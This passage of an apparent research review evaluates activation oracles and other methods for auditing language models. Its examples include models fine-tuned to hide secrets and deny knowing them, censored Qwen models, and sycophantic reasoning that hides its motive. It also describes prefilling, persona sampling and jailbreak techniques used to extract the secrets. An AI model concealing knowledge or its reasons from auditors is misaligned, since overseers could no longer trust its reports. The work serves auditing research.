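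A related experiment varied what the reader knew and kept the target the same. The target had learned the shuffled facts, and the reader received the target's vector for a name and a prompt listing other names and their attributes. An ordinary reader averaged 2% to 3%, depending on the layer, while one that had also learned the shuffled facts averaged 19% to 35%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the reader supplies most or all of the knowledge. The comparison shows that the reader needed to know the facts, but showing that its knowledge was enough would also require testing the taught reader on a target that hadn't learned them.

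In one case, a reader did get information from the target that the reader hadn't learned itself. Li and colleagues reversed the question. The target read a person's six shuffled attributes followed by "Their name is", and the reader had to supply the name. The reader had learned the original facts, so it had learned the names but not their new attributes. Given vectors from the target's top layers, it never got a full name right, but it got part of the name right in up to 14% of cases. That figure was zero when the target had learned only the original facts.

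In its late layers, the target was about to output the first name. The reader is a closely related model that receives the target's vector at the same layer, so it tends to output that name too. To continue with the surname, it would have needed information about who fit the description. The first name did come from the target's weights, but it was only the target's next word, and Li and colleagues point out that the logit lens would be a better tool for finding it.

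### Activation oracles and the shuffled people

Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing their more broadly trained oracles. The original dataset was not public at the time, so they built their own version with 100 people. They used only shuffled facts, moving the values of each attribute between people separately so that nobody kept their original value. This removes the clues from names but keeps words that the oracle knows. As before, the oracle received activations from "My name is" and a name. It had never seen the biographies, so it could not know the shuffled facts.

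Across the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, it reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the oracles extract some information that exists only in the target's weights. With 600 questions per model, chance variation in a score of 14% is about 1.4 points, so the rise on the open models is real, but it may not all come from reading the activations.

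The untrained reader is a weak baseline for that purpose, because it can fail by rambling or by treating the placeholders as text. Karvonen and colleagues likewise attribute the untrained models' near-chance scores on their classification tests to sensitivity to the prompt's format. An oracle trained on a million examples has learned to give a definite answer, which is sometimes right by luck. The shuffling may also push the untrained score below blind guessing. A reader that infers Egypt from the name Ahmed Hassan is certain to be wrong, because the shuffling has moved him to another country.

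Karvonen and colleagues mention that often only three to five of the 100 people share a value, so blindly guessing a typical value would be right 3% to 5% of the time. But a guesser would choose popular values. Suppose that 20 people share the most common sport, 20 the most common board game, 10 the most common music genre, and 5 each the most common country, food and drink. A guesser who always gave those answers would be right on 65 of 600 questions, or 11%. The oracles' lead on the open models would then shrink from nine points to three. If about four people shared each value, nearly all of the lead would remain.

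Guessing can't plausibly explain the 35% on Haiku. A single value would have to belong to about a third of the people, on average across all six attributes, but values in this dataset often have three to five holders. This is the best evidence from PersonaQA that a reader can recover facts from a target's weights. The result is hard to explain, though, because the Haiku oracle differs from the others in several ways. Training changed all of its weights rather than a small set of added ones, the activations it read came from a single middle layer, and they replaced the placeholder's vector instead of being added to it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may also have absorbed the biographies differently. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without Haiku's weights.

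Results from the open models also give some indirect evidence that oracles read activations. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts did poorly, much as LIT had for Li and colleagues. Most of the improvement came from adding the context-prediction task, which isn't an obvious way to teach a model to guess details such as favourite foods. If the oracle had improved only by guessing better, the question-and-answer data should have been enough.

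The experimenters could replace these estimates with a measurement by adding an easy control. They would run the unmodified model on the same 100 names, give its activations to the same oracle and ask the same questions. That model never learned the shuffled facts, so any right answers would be luck.

*Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, a preliminary replication on the forum LessWrong, is the nearest thing to this control. It reports that the published Qwen3-8B oracle gets 60% on yes/no questions about the invented people without any activations, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Karvonen and colleagues had reported 69% with activations. If the figures were comparable, activations would account for nine of the 19 points above chance, but the replication warns against comparing them directly because of a suspected bug that randomises the questions whose right answer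 is "no".

A score of 60% without activations is surprising, because half the answers are "yes" and guessing should score about 50%. This may be because popular values appear more often in the true statements than in the false ones. An oracle that answers "yes" for football and "no" for an obscure sport would then score above 50% without any information about the person.

PersonaQA remains useful because a particularly strong text-only baseline can't compute the facts it tests. In an early run reported in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same objective as an oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. The two models performed similarly, though the researchers consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. A tie is unsurprising when the target model is unmodified, since a copy of it can compute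 much the same activations from the text. With PersonaQA, the copy lacks the fine-tuning that taught the target the facts. Bauer and colleagues similarly say that oracles could still help to audit other models even if the text-only model matched them everywhere. They include PersonaQA in their own tests for oracles, with scores adjusted for chance.

### How high a perfect reader could score

Whether a score of 14% is poor or respectable depends on whether a perfect reader would get, say, 80% or 20%. The fine-tuned targets answer more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, so the facts are in their weights. But a reader sees only the activations from "My name is" followed by a name. The target may not retrieve a person's favourite board game until it is asked, and in that case no reader could find the game in those activations.

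Karvonen and colleagues couldn't train linear probes on their own data, because most values had too few examples. They argue that the ceiling on accuracy is probably low, partly because the probes that Li and colleagues trained on the fantasy world got only about 25%. But those probes chose among at most ten values, so guessing alone gives 10% or more, and they had only 160 people to learn from, with one vector of 4,096 numbers for each. The low score could be due to weak probes as easily as missing information, and it can't be applied to a dataset with many more possible answers. Bauer and colleagues found on other tasks that narrowly trained oracles matched linear probes but never clearly exceeded them, so a well-trained probe is a sensible standard of comparison. Training one for PersonaQA would require a version of the dataset with enough people per value.

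The other reason is that the targets' knowledge is brittle. They can answer correctly when asked what Maria Silva's favourite sport is, but when asked whether it is hockey, they are right about 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. That is plausible, but a model can also retrieve the fact and still fail a yes/no question because it doesn't compare the fact with the suggestion. On Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better than the targets on these questions, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may extract information that the targets can't easily use. The replication makes this doubtful for Qwen, because an oracle without activations also beat 55%.

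The same replication gives a more direct clue about the ceiling. Its author trained a reader with about one six-hundredth as many trained parameters as the published oracle. Unlike the published oracle, this reader dropped to chance when the activations were removed. On open questions, it scored 6.8% with the target's default prompt and 11.5% with a prompt that primed the target before the activations were collected. If that result holds up, part of the low score on PersonaQA comes from a prompt that does little to make the target retrieve the facts.

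## Models trained to keep a secret

An auditor could learn the PersonaQA facts by asking the target. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) removed this option by training models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. They then measured which methods helped an auditor discover that knowledge, and black-box methods did best. Activation oracles later outperformed the other white-box methods, but on one of the three secrets they still score more than 30 points below the best black-box method.

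### A guessing game that gives the word away

The first of these models came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, Google's nine-billion-parameter model, to play a version of the party game Taboo, each with a different common noun as its secret word. Each model gives hints about its word but never writes it or confirms a correct guess. The training conversations leave the word out too, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

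They sent each target ten prompts and read its activations over the reply. For the logit lens, they averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, discarded the tokens the target had written, and kept the most probable of the rest. They got a second set of candidates from a sparse autoencoder at the same layer. The black-box methods included asking the target outright, prefilling (writing the start of the target's reply and letting the target finish it), and showing the target's hints to another model, Gemma 3 12B. The table gives the percentage of targets whose word came up in at least one of ten attempts, and the percentage of all attempts that succeeded.

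| Method | At least one success in ten | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Prefilling, before any play | 15 | 2 |
| Prefilling, after three turns of play | 70 | 57.5 |
| Another model reading the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, top token | 35 | 16.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35 | 12 |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75 | 35 |
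| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55 | 35 |

The logit lens does much better than asking outright, but worse than a model that has read only the hints. The five-token version of the logit lens found fewer of the words than that model, even though it could produce up to 50 candidates over ten replies and the model made only ten guesses, one per reply. Its surviving share is −27%, with asking outright as the weak baseline and the hint reader as the strong one.

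The replies here already reveal the secret, so the experiment can't show that anyone needs activations to find it. Cywiński and colleagues give the hint reader little weight because they doubt it would work on a model that actively conceals an objective, and they may well be right about such models.

### Three secrets and a small auditor

The later paper, from October 2025, kept the word game and added two other secrets.

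- **A word.** Three models hide "gold", "moon" and "flag".
- **An encoded instruction.** The prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction about the style of the answer, such as to deliver it as a telegram. The instruction is in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The target, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, obeys the instruction but won't reveal it.
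- **The user's gender.** The target learned from first-person questions, for instance about how much iron the user needs. In one model's training data the answers always suit a woman, and in another's they always suit a man. Further examples teach both models to deny that they know.

Before any auditing, the researchers checked that the targets had learned their secrets. For example, they told the word model to hint at any word it liked, to see whether it chose its secret word. On tests like this, the targets did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in their prompt.

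Cywiński and colleagues used another language model as the auditor. They chose one smaller than the target because people who audit the most capable models may have only weaker models to help them. They told the auditor in advance what kind of secret to look for.

| Secret | Auditor | What the auditor knows in advance | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Gemma 3 4B | The target has a secret word | The word, in one guess |
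| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | The target follows an encoded instruction | The instruction, with the best of five guesses counting |
| Gender | Gemma 3 4B | The target has learned the user's gender | Male or female, in one guess |

GPT-4 rates how close each guessed instruction is in meaning to the real one, so a score of 59% for the instruction measures similarity, not the share of guesses that were exactly right. Random guessing would score 50% on gender.

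In the baseline condition, the auditor sees one prompt and the target's reply. Each method adds to this transcript, so these are addition tests. The white-box methods add tokens or feature labels from one middle layer of the target. For the secret word, the logit lens supplies its 100 most probable tokens. Another method compares the activation with each token's input embedding and lists the closest matches. The sparse autoencoder supplies its most active features, with a penalty for features that are active on almost any text.

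The black-box methods have the target generate a new reply. Besides prefilling, they include user persona sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message. The target may have learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant, so it could reveal the secret when writing as the user. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant that reveals secrets. The researchers also tried disturbing the target by sampling at high temperature and by fuzzing, which adds random noise to the activations. Fuzzing requires access to the target's internals, but it doesn't read them.

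### Ordinary prompts and the base-model control

In one set of prompts, the user makes an ordinary request, such as asking the word model for a hint or asking one of the other models how to sit at a desk or what clouds are. The reply can reveal the secret, because the word model hints at its word and the instruction model writes in the required style. The gender model's replies reveal less, because the researchers chose questions where gender rarely matters.

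On these prompts, lists from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder significantly raised the auditor's success in most settings. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of features, which tend to be too broad to identify a particular word.

Cywiński and colleagues then applied the same tools to the original model, before any fine-tuning, and gave the results to the auditor in the same way. These lists didn't help, and some misled the auditor. The only exception was the encoded instruction; the original model can already decode some Base64.

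This control rules out the possibility that the activations merely repeated the text, since the original model's activations would then have been nearly as useful. It also rules out the possibility that the auditor's instructions produced the gains. When the auditor is given a list of tokens, its instructions tell it to treat high-probability tokens as strong evidence, but the same instructions did not improve its results with the original model's tokens. In the word game, the activations also come from the tokens that open the assistant's turn, before the target has written any hints. The useful information must therefore have come from fine-tuning.

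But the gains don't show that the reply lacked this information. The auditor has only four billion parameters and may miss a hint that a better reader would understand. In the earlier paper, a model three times that size guessed the word from a single reply 54.5% of the time. Repeating the test with a stronger auditor would check this. Using a small auditor makes sense as practice for supervising models more capable than their supervisors, but the test then measures how much the tools help a weak reader of text, and they might not help a strong one.

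### Direct questions

In the other set of prompts, the user demands the secret. This set is the better test of whether activations add any information, because the target usually refuses and the auditor can't learn the secret from a refusal.

Prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and on gender. The white-box methods also improved on the baseline for all three secrets, but by less. High-temperature sampling, fuzzing on its own and many-shot jailbreaking achieved little. The many-shot attack may have failed partly because Gemma 2 accepts only about 8,000 tokens, too few for many examples.

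Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse to reveal its secret without recalling it. An auditor could get around this with a question that makes the model use the secret without stating it, such as a request for a word unrelated to the secret one. It seems fair to choose prompts that suit the white-box methods, since the researchers also chose prompts to suit the black-box methods.

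The choice of opening can greatly affect how well prefilling works. The researchers tested ten openings per secret on a separate set of validation prompts. On the instruction, all ten scored between 98% and 100%. On gender, scores ranged from 45% to 88%, and the average of 59% was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the right answers, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know them and could easily choose a poor one. The researchers also picked layers for the white-box methods by experiment, so this problem lowers confidence in all the tuned scores and doesn't favour either side.

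The word was much harder to extract. Nine of the ten openings never produced it on the validation prompts, and the best did so 5% of the time. The target rarely refused but usually named a wrong word, such as "secret". The researchers suspected that training had suppressed one English token but not the idea behind it, so they asked for the word in other languages. Neither this request alone nor writing the whole prompt in another language worked, but combining the request with prefilling greatly raised the success rate. Adding noise to the activations also raised the best opening's success rate from 5% to 17%, with a margin of about six points either way. On the other two secrets, noise made prefilling less effective.

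The word model's resistance to prefilling is therefore mostly a quirk of its training. It has learned not to produce the token "gold", which is a much weaker form of secrecy than not revealing the secret at all. An activation reader that beats the standard black-box score on this task may not beat every black-box method, because that score leaves out the one that worked.

### What changed between the two versions

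In the first version of the October paper, black-box methods worked best on two of the three secrets, and white-box methods worked better on the third, the secret word. In the revised version, black-box methods worked best on all three.

The difference was in the training data. The word model's original dataset had 300 conversations that introduced the secret and 150 that taught the model to protect it. The gender model's had 500 and 225. Training on so few examples about a single subject can bias a model's activations towards that subject, even on unrelated text. A white-box method can then find the secret in almost any of the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues feared that this would make such methods unrealistically effective, so they mixed in ten unrelated chat examples for every one that introduced the secret, or about 3,000 for the word model and 5,000 for the gender model.

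On direct questions about the word, the best white-box method tested now gets 4%. The models still used their secrets about as well as a model given the secret in its prompt, so they had not lost them. The extra data apparently removed a trace that made the secret easy to read.

The base-model control couldn't have revealed the problem. The original model has neither the secret nor the bias, so its activations are useless to the auditor whether the white-box method has found knowledge the model uses or a side effect of hasty training. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the training. They could build the same model organism with no unrelated data, then with ten and a hundred times as much unrelated data as trait data, and plot the white-box method's lead at each ratio. A lead that shrinks steadily is unlikely to survive in a commercial model, where any one trait comes from a tiny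 fraction of the training data, much smaller than in even the tenfold mixture.

The same caution applies whenever a white-box method leads on a model organism, even if it was compared fairly with black-box methods. The word model's suppressed token also made black-box methods look worse than they should. On this task, the first version therefore overstated the white-box methods' performance, and the standard comparison still understates that of the black-box methods.

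### Activation oracles on the same models

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on all three secrets, using the direct questions. The oracle receives the activations of every token in the prompt and answers one question about the secret, such as what the secret word is. The baselines are Cywiński and colleagues' published scores.

| Secret | Best earlier white-box method | Activation oracle | Best black-box method |
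|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 4% | 21% | No better than the oracle |
| Instruction | 52% | 59% | Over 90% |
| Gender | No better than the oracle | 97% | Over 90%, but no better than the oracle |

Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles match or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets but trail it by more than 30 points on the third, the instruction. Each result means something different because an outsider can learn different things from the text in each case.

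Gender gives the clearest evidence that the oracle reads something from the activations. The male and female models receive the same questions, so the oracle can't tell them apart by recovering the prompt. It scored 97%, or 94% after correcting for guessing. Its training included questions about whether a text describes a man or a woman, which may have helped, but an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts still reached 91%. That score depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The next-best rate gave only 65%.

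Still, the user's gender isn't privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense. Black-box methods also recover it more than 90% of the time, so the oracle leads by less than seven points. The oracle is more convenient here, since the auditor can ask a plain question instead of searching for an opening that makes the target reveal it. The published black-box scores for gender and the instruction contradict Karvonen and colleagues' claim that auditing games like these use hidden behaviours that black-box prompting can't easily detect.

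The word result is also too good to be explained by luck. Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 models with different secret words, so an oracle that always named the same word would be right at most 5% of the time. The comparison with earlier white-box methods is less certain. Cywiński and colleagues published averages over three words, so the 21% and the 4% may not refer to the same set of models. Also, with the logit lens, a model with four billion parameters picks one word from a list of 100 tokens, while the oracle has nine billion parameters and reads the vectors itself. The smaller model may sometimes pick the wrong word from a list that contains the secret one. Giving the same lists to a stronger model would show how much of the 17-point difference comes from the oracle's ability to read activations.

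The evidence that the oracle beats black-box methods at finding the secret word is weaker still, because it comes from the standard comparison. The oracle has not yet been tested against a stronger baseline, prefilling combined with another language.

A text-only baseline would recover the instruction more accurately than the oracle does. The prompt contains the instruction in Base64, which any programmer can decode exactly with a standard tool, so Karvonen and colleagues are wrong to write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. Cywiński and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor because it can't decode Base64, since the task would otherwise have been trivial. The oracle is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, which has some ability to decode Base64. It could get its 59% through text inversion, by recovering the encoded string from the activations and then decoding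 it.

The seven-point lead over the earlier white-box score also depends on where the activations are inserted into the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues insert them after the second layer, which they chose partly because of results on these same evaluations. Inserting them after the first layer, as Pan and colleagues had done, lowered the instruction score by 11%, enough to remove most or all of the lead.

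### Tokens, questions and turns

The oracle scores higher on the word when it gets the vector of the single token that opens the assistant's turn than when it gets the vectors of the whole prompt. For the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions, this change raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%, about what the full oracle gets from the whole prompt after training on more than 900,000 further examples. On gender, using only the last ten tokens raised the full oracle's score from 97.0% to 99.5%. On the other tests, including PersonaQA, the whole prompt worked better than a single token.

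Karvonen and colleagues concede that an auditor who doesn't know the answers couldn't find the best tokens by trial and error. They use the whole prompt for their main results, so choosing tokens hasn't inflated those scores. When the secret is a word, the comparison puts the oracle at a disadvantage, because the earlier white-box methods took their activations only from the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

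The choice of question isn't a strong objection to the oracles either. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret and used the one that scored better on validation prompts. The black-box methods got more tuning, with ten openings for prefilling and up to 100 combinations of messages for user persona sampling. More effort on the oracles' questions might have raised their scores.

A more serious problem is that the black-box auditor gets only one transcript and at most one new reply per trial before guessing. A real auditor could keep talking to the model, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets in a longer conversation. This makes it hard to show that anyone needs special methods to find them.

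In their own earlier experiment with the word game, prefilling succeeded in 2% of attempts before any play and in 57.5% after three turns of hints. Those models were trained differently from the later ones, so these rates can't be compared directly with the oracle's 21%. But the later models still give hints, and a separate program had checked that the hints in their training data were good enough to identify the word. An auditor can therefore ask for a hint instead of the word itself. The gender model could be harder to question this way, because its ordinary replies often contain no obvious clue, but a few questions about health or clothing would probably be enough.

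A fair comparison would give both auditors the same number of replies from the target, for instance 20. The black-box auditor would see only the conversation, and the white-box auditor would see the same conversation along with readings of the activations. If a strong language model played both auditors and did better with the activations, the gain would be useful even if black-box methods could eventually match it by asking more questions.

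### Later readings of the hidden word

Other researchers have since used the word models to test new methods. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares what the models reveal in their replies with what probes, the logit lens and an oracle recover from the activations. It concludes that a model's activations can reveal a secret that its behaviour hides. The replies come from the same prompts as the activations, so they are a weaker baseline than the best black-box elicitation. The paper improves on exact-match scoring by also counting close associates of the word and recording how highly the oracle ranks the right answer. An oracle that answers "treasure" when the word is "gold" scores zero on an exact match but would still help an auditor.

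*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes the base-model control in its method. It divides activations into regions and looks for those that the fine-tuned model's activations fall into much more often than the original model's. Both models process the same prompts, and the method reads their activations at the start of the assistant's turn, before any hints. Taking the four top tokens from each of the two most suspicious regions gives up to eight candidates, which included the secret for 13 of 21 models (62%), whereas the oracle had to give one answer. The paper also lists a region for every secret, but those regions were chosen after checking all the candidates, which an auditor who didn't know the word couldn't do.

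A third method, from *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the scores that the fine-tuned and original models give possible next tokens, without reading activations. For a model hiding the word "smile", the top nine tokens included "photographers", "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs". Most of the rest were pronouns following a dash. The model had learned to suppress "smile" but not the words associated with it, so someone who saw this list might well guess the secret. In principle this is a black-box method, because it uses only the fine-tuned model's output. But it requires the full list of token scores and a copy of the original model, and companies that sell access to their models usually provide neither.

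### Secrets that nobody planted for a test

All these target models learned their secrets in one short round of fine-tuning, which may not resemble how a commercial model learns to withhold information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran (2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political topics. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. They sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge and have learned to suppress it.

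Three techniques most reliably raised the number of truthful answers. The first samples without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The second, few-shot prompting, puts a few worked examples in the prompt. The third fine-tunes the model on general examples of honesty. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. None of the three reads activations, although fine-tuning requires access to the weights. The first two move the model away from the assistant's usual role, as do prefilling and user persona sampling, which worked on the planted secrets.

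These models avoid one of the main weaknesses of model organisms, because nobody chose the training data to make a secret easy or hard to find. But they would be a poor test of activation readers unless the questions changed, because the facts about Tiananmen are public and a reader could answer correctly from its own general knowledge, just as it could with New Zealand's currency. It would be more informative to ask the reader something about the target that other models have no information about, such as which false statement the target is about to make or which of two little-known topics its developer trained it to avoid. Researchers could check the reader's answers against the target's later replies and compare them with the predictions of a model that had seen only the prompt.

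## Reasoning traces: activations against the nearby words

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read the chain of thought, so an activation reader is worth using on such a model only if it reveals something the chain of thought leaves out. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, looked for such cases with the published oracle for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and found few. Bauer and colleagues replied that some of the failures came from the scoring and from giving the oracle too few activations.

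### Why an oracle repeats the words nearby

Context prediction makes up about 600,000 of the oracle's million training examples, so most of its training rewards recovering nearby words. Suppose the target model writes about modular arithmetic, then writes "Wait", and the oracle is asked what the model is uncertain about. The answer "modular arithmetic" could come from signs of uncertainty in the activations or from recovering the phrase. Li and colleagues had shown that recovered text is enough to match a trained reader's score on factual questions.

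Jakkli and colleagues measured how well the oracle recovers words from a chain of thought. In predicting the next tokens, it scored 38% on F1, a measure of overlap between the predicted and actual tokens, while a language model given the same tokens as text scored 30%. In predicting the previous tokens, the oracle scored 45% and the text-only model 20%. The oracle's lead is about three times as large on previous tokens. Its activations hold traces of those tokens, which the text-only model never sees but anyone with the transcript can read.

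When the nearby words don't supply an answer, the oracle is often vague or wrong. A language model judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's responses to 33 problems from several fields as generic. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle said the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". It correctly identified the task as counting arrangements with repeated items, but got the objects wrong. On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish and hens' eggs.

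### Why the model is about to backtrack

The largest experiment concerns backtracking, when a model stops partway through its reasoning to check or redo a step. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 chains of thought on arithmetic problems. A language model then picked out 2,300 points where the reasoning changed course, and the researchers chose points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one example, the model being studied reaches −4006 and then begins to verify its last step.

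The oracle received activations from the five tokens before the change, from the word "Wait" and the full stop before it, or from both sets of tokens. It answered three questions, with details for each: whether the model was missing information, whether it was uncertain, and whether it was considering alternatives.

| Stage | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning changes course | 2,300 | 100% |
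| The oracle's answer is correct and specific | 230 | 10% |
| A model with only the preceding text could not give that answer | 100 | 4% |

Text alone therefore accounts for 130 of the 230 good answers, or 57%. The other 100 don't measure the oracle's lead over the text, because the filter removes the oracle's successes that a text-only model can match but doesn't count the points where the text-only model would be right and the oracle wrong.

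Some of the 100 may also be lucky guesses, since there are a limited number of reasons to recheck a sum. The oracle gave nine answers per point, one for each combination of three questions and three sets of tokens. If one good answer was enough for a point to count, a success rate of 1.2% per answer would produce the 10%. Jakkli and colleagues describe the 10% both as a share of the oracle's outputs and as a share of the points, so it isn't clear which rule they used. They could estimate how often guesses succeed by giving the oracle activations from an unrelated chain of thought and grading its answers the same way.

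They also ran two text-only baselines. A language model that saw only the tokens under the activations got 0 of 181 right. One that also saw the user's prompt got 51 right, but they don't give the total. If it was again 181, the score is 28%, nearly three times the oracle's 10%. Yet they write that the oracle did better than both baselines. That would be true if the 51 came out of all 2,300 points, which is 2%, or if the 181 were cases where the oracle had already succeeded, but no baseline could beat the oracle on cases chosen that way. The most useful baseline would be a model that reads everything up to the change of course, scored on all 2,300 points.

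The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions with four plausible options for 15 changes of course, and the oracle got 66% right. A language model that saw only the tokens themselves (a full stop or question mark and "Wait") got 47%. Chance is 25%, so the surviving share of the oracle's lead over chance is (66 − 47)/(66 − 25), or 46%.

These scores mean that the oracle answered 10 questions correctly and the text-only model answered 7. One more correct answer from the text-only model would have lowered the share to about a third. Even if the oracle got the same 7 right plus 3 more, there would be a one-in-eight probability that chance would favor it on all 3.

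The 47% is also surprisingly high for a model given almost no text. Some options must be more likely than others regardless of the problem, so this is closer to a prior-only baseline than a text-only one. A reader of the full text would probably have done much better. In the example that Jakkli and colleagues print, the target had just written a question about which of two results, 168 or 840, was correct, and the right option was that the target was uncertain between two conflicting results.

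### The same words in a different state

A better control for text inversion takes activations from the same words but changes the text before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. One problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool in the complete version but only its floor area in the other. They took 54 phrases from the target's reasoning that don't reveal whether the problem is complete, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the target was missing information.

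| Problem | Words under the activations | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases when the problem changed but the words stayed the same. Its rate of reporting missing information changed by 21 points when the same incomplete problem was paired with different words. Nearly all of its apparent ability to tell complete problems from incomplete ones therefore came from the words. It named the missing fact in 0 of 54 cases according to the detailed results, and in 1 according to the summary.

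This is strong evidence about the oracle's answers, but the reason for the failure is less certain. When the target writes "That means we only need to", its activations may not represent the missing fact, in which case no method of reading them could find it. A probe trained to distinguish the complete problem from the incomplete one, using activations on identical words, would settle this. The oracle could also be responding too weakly to change its yes/no verdict. For example, its probability of "yes" could rise from 70% to 90% on the incomplete problem, and the verdict would stay the same.

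A later experiment shows that an oracle can miss information that is present in the activations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, then ran the target again without the hint to determine whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but a language model reading the oracle's description of them recovered little of it. The test conditions were poor for the oracle, which was given only one vector, from a layer it was not trained on, and the request "Describe this text."

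Passing the fixed-words test wouldn't prove that an oracle had found privileged information either, because the two versions of a problem differ in their text. The oracle could pass by recovering the prompt, which an auditor usually has. A stricter control keeps the whole text fixed and changes the target model's weights, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* did with its fine-tuned models.

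Jakkli and colleagues also tried edits closer to the tokens whose activations the oracle reads. They started from cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why the target backtracked, then edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason. In one case, the target had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and after the edit it checked only the last digit. The oracle read the activations of the same tokens, a full stop and "Wait", in both versions, but its answer changed from algebraic identities to doubt about the other digits.

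Many edits stopped the target from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason, which left 15 usable cases. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, repeated its old answer in five and gave a new but wrong answer in two. In all eight successes, it used a keyword from just before the tokens it read. Jakkli and colleagues take this as a sign of text inversion.

The keywords are weak evidence of that, because the reason for backtracking usually appears just before it, so a reader that had found the target's real doubt would often use the same words. Moving the real reason several sentences back and putting an irrelevant keyword next to "Wait" would show whether the oracle finds the doubt or picks up nearby words. The eight successes do establish that the oracle used the activations, since the tokens were identical. Together with the 53 unchanged verdicts, they suggest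 that the oracle picks up changes in the last few words much more easily than changes in the problem statement.

The oracle can also detect a change in the target's state that has almost no effect on the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept of a pirate to the target's activations, weakly enough that its reply to a question about its day hardly changed. A language model that read the reply did not detect the change, while the oracle described the target as contemplating the sea. Text inversion can't explain this, because the reply doesn't mention the sea. But a single concept added directly to the activations is probably much easier to find than a missing premise. Jakkli and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model organism may add a similar bias, which would help explain why oracles do well on model organisms and badly on ordinary reasoning.

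### With the activations taken away

An oracle can also answer from the knowledge in its own weights. To test for this, Jakkli and colleagues prompted the target on three subjects that Qwen's developers had trained it to censor, then questioned the oracle with and without the target's activations. They also gave an ordinary copy of Qwen the transcript and the same questions. The table shows how many of three questions got an answer revealing that the target was censoring something.

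| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Qwen with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total of nine** | **5** | **7** | **5** |

The oracle did slightly better without activations, although two questions out of nine are too few to show that activations hurt. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it contains the censored facts, and a question about organ harvesting mentions a sensitive topic even without activations. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training the oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions also weakened its censorship. An auditor who saw only the first column might conclude that the oracle had detected that the target was hiding something.

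Answers that barely change from problem to problem are another sign that the oracle isn't relying on the activations. Jakkli and colleagues had the target answer arithmetic problems without any reasoning, and asked the oracle which number the target would give. The oracle answered "10" or "12" to almost every problem, though the correct answers in the printed examples ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. They didn't check whether the oracle ranked the correct number high among its likely answers. They also should have compared the oracle's answers with the number the target was about to write, because a model that answers a long sum without reasoning may well get it wrong.

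The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations. This run takes little compute, and it would also have helped interpret several of the results on invented people and secret words.

### Sycophancy and the choice of score

A sycophantic model changes its answer to agree with the user. Jakkli and colleagues collected moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its verdict when the user stated a preference, then tested the oracle on ten prompts with the preference and ten without. Qwen3-32B always answered A without the preference and B with it. Its chain of thought argued for B without mentioning the user, so the text contained no admission of sycophancy that the oracle could repeat.

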